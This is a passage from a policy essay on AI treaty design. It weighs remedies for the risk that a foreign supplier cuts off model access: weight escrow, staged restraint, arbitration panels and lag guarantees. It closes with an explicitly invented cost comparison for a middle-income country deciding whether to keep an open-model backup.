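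The reserve could get its model through escrow. Buyers of essential business software sometimes require the maker to leave a copy of the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it if the maker goes out of business. An AI supplier could likewise deposit a model's weights with a custodian, and would lose control of them if it withdrew access without cause. But no one could reverse a release, thieves could target another copy, and the deposit would go out of date unless the supplier kept adding newer models. The custodian could reduce the risk of an irreversible release by running the model on the reserve chips and never handing over the weights. The recipient would then depend on the custodian instead of the supplier, which is an improvement if the custodian wants nothing else from the recipient.

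If restraint came in reversible stages, the recipient would first pause its largest training runs but keep its staff and chips, and it would go further only as the supplier delivered the promised access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when the first party to defect gains the smallest advantage in the race. Small steps should help because neither side would gain much by breaking the deal at any one of them.

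The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows both the benefit and the risk of this remedy. After the United States withdrew, Iran at first kept to the limits, then gradually abandoned them as American sanctions tightened (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Because Iran had kept an enrichment programme, it could respond when the promised benefits disappeared. But the same programme let it shorten its breakout time, which is why a supplier would want restraint to be harder to reverse. A paused AI programme would probably also decay even if nobody dismantled it, since good engineers are unlikely to stay in case a treaty fails.

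Another remedy is to have an outside panel decide when a supplier may cut off access. The treaty would list the permitted grounds, such as a breach that inspectors have confirmed, and set a notice period. The fuel bank, where the IAEA's Director General decides who qualifies, is a partial precedent. Governments would insist on an exception for emergencies, because few would leave a dangerous model online while the panel deliberated. The treaty might allow an immediate suspension that lapsed after 14 days unless the panel confirmed it. Under that rule, the June 2026 order would have lapsed before Washington lifted it, unless the panel had confirmed the order.

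The panel could rule that the supplier had broken the agreement, which would free the recipient to resume frontier development. But it could not switch the model back on, and an American company would still have to obey American law. The threat to resume development would be credible only if the recipient still had the people and chips to do so, so this remedy works better alongside reversible stages.

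A supplier might also keep the service running but let it fall behind. To prevent this, it could guarantee that the recipient's model would never be more than, say, six months older than the supplier's best. Stafford and Trager's idea of sharing everything learned up to a certain date is similar. At the pace implied by Mozilla's figures, the newest model could complete tasks about 2.1 times as long as a model six months older could, and about 4.5 times as long as a model a year older could.

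Inspectors would have trouble checking such a guarantee, because the supplier may not have released or even announced its best model. A six-month lag would also be too generous to the supplier at present, since anyone can download models about three months behind the best closed ones.

Recipients are better protected if, besides these remedies, they have something the supplier needs. The Future Society, a research organisation, suggests that Europe could build data centres that foreign companies want to use and trade that capacity for frontier access agreements or a guaranteed share of the computing, but it is unsure whether hosting would give Europe enough leverage. The host could seize the equipment, which is a weakness of shared nuclear plants but would protect the recipient here. That risk might also discourage the supplier from building there.

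### A middle-income country's choice

Suppose a middle-income country wants AI for its tax office, hospitals and schools. It can use a hosted American model, run an open model on its own chips, or train a frontier model itself. In this invented example, the hosted model is worth $1,000 million a year after fees. The open model is worth $800 million after running costs, because it is somewhat weaker and local staff have to maintain it. If the supplier cuts the country off, the country loses the whole year's benefit from the hosted model and another $1,000 million in disruption. This assumption is pessimistic, given how short the June 2026 cut-off was.

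The country could also use the hosted model and keep an open one ready as a backup. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s would cost about $155 million, or $39 million a year if they lasted four years. Electricity would add about $6 million a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, and a small staff might bring the total to $50 million a year. In a year with a cut-off, the backup would provide a reduced service worth $600 million before its costs, and would avoid the disruption.

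For the third option, Dennis and colleagues report that leading developers may spend as much as $1 billion on computing for a single training run by 2027. If the country needed one such run each year to keep up, and its model was as useful as the hosted one, the programme would at best break even, even before counting researchers' pay.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Hosted model only | Hosted model with open backup | Open model only | Own frontier programme |
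|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $980 million | $946 million | $800 million | Zero or less |
| 5% | $900 million | $930 million | $800 million | Zero or less |
| 20% | $600 million | $870 million | $800 million | Zero or less |

On these figures, the backup is worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off exceeds about 3 per cent a year. The country would lose little by renouncing frontier development, because it has no good reason to attempt it. It could accept access that can be withdrawn as long as the treaty let it keep the backup. In negotiations, it should probably care more about the right to download and adapt open models, and to buy replacement chips, than about getting the supplier's newest model a few months earlier.

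India could ask for more. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India as the largest open market for the technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggests that it might use this position to demand both frontier models and the means to develop them locally. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at the G7 summit that democratic countries must have unfettered access to the top models to protect critical infrastructure. Smaller countries have less to bargain with unless they negotiate together.

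The backup would be harder to maintain under a strict treaty. MIRI's draft would let the country keep running an existing model in a monitored data centre, but would prohibit training it further with more than 10^23 FLOP. If the treaty also stopped developers from publishing the weights of strong models, the country's open model would fall further behind the hosted one each year. The drafters would then need to offer a replacement, such as newer models held by a custodian.
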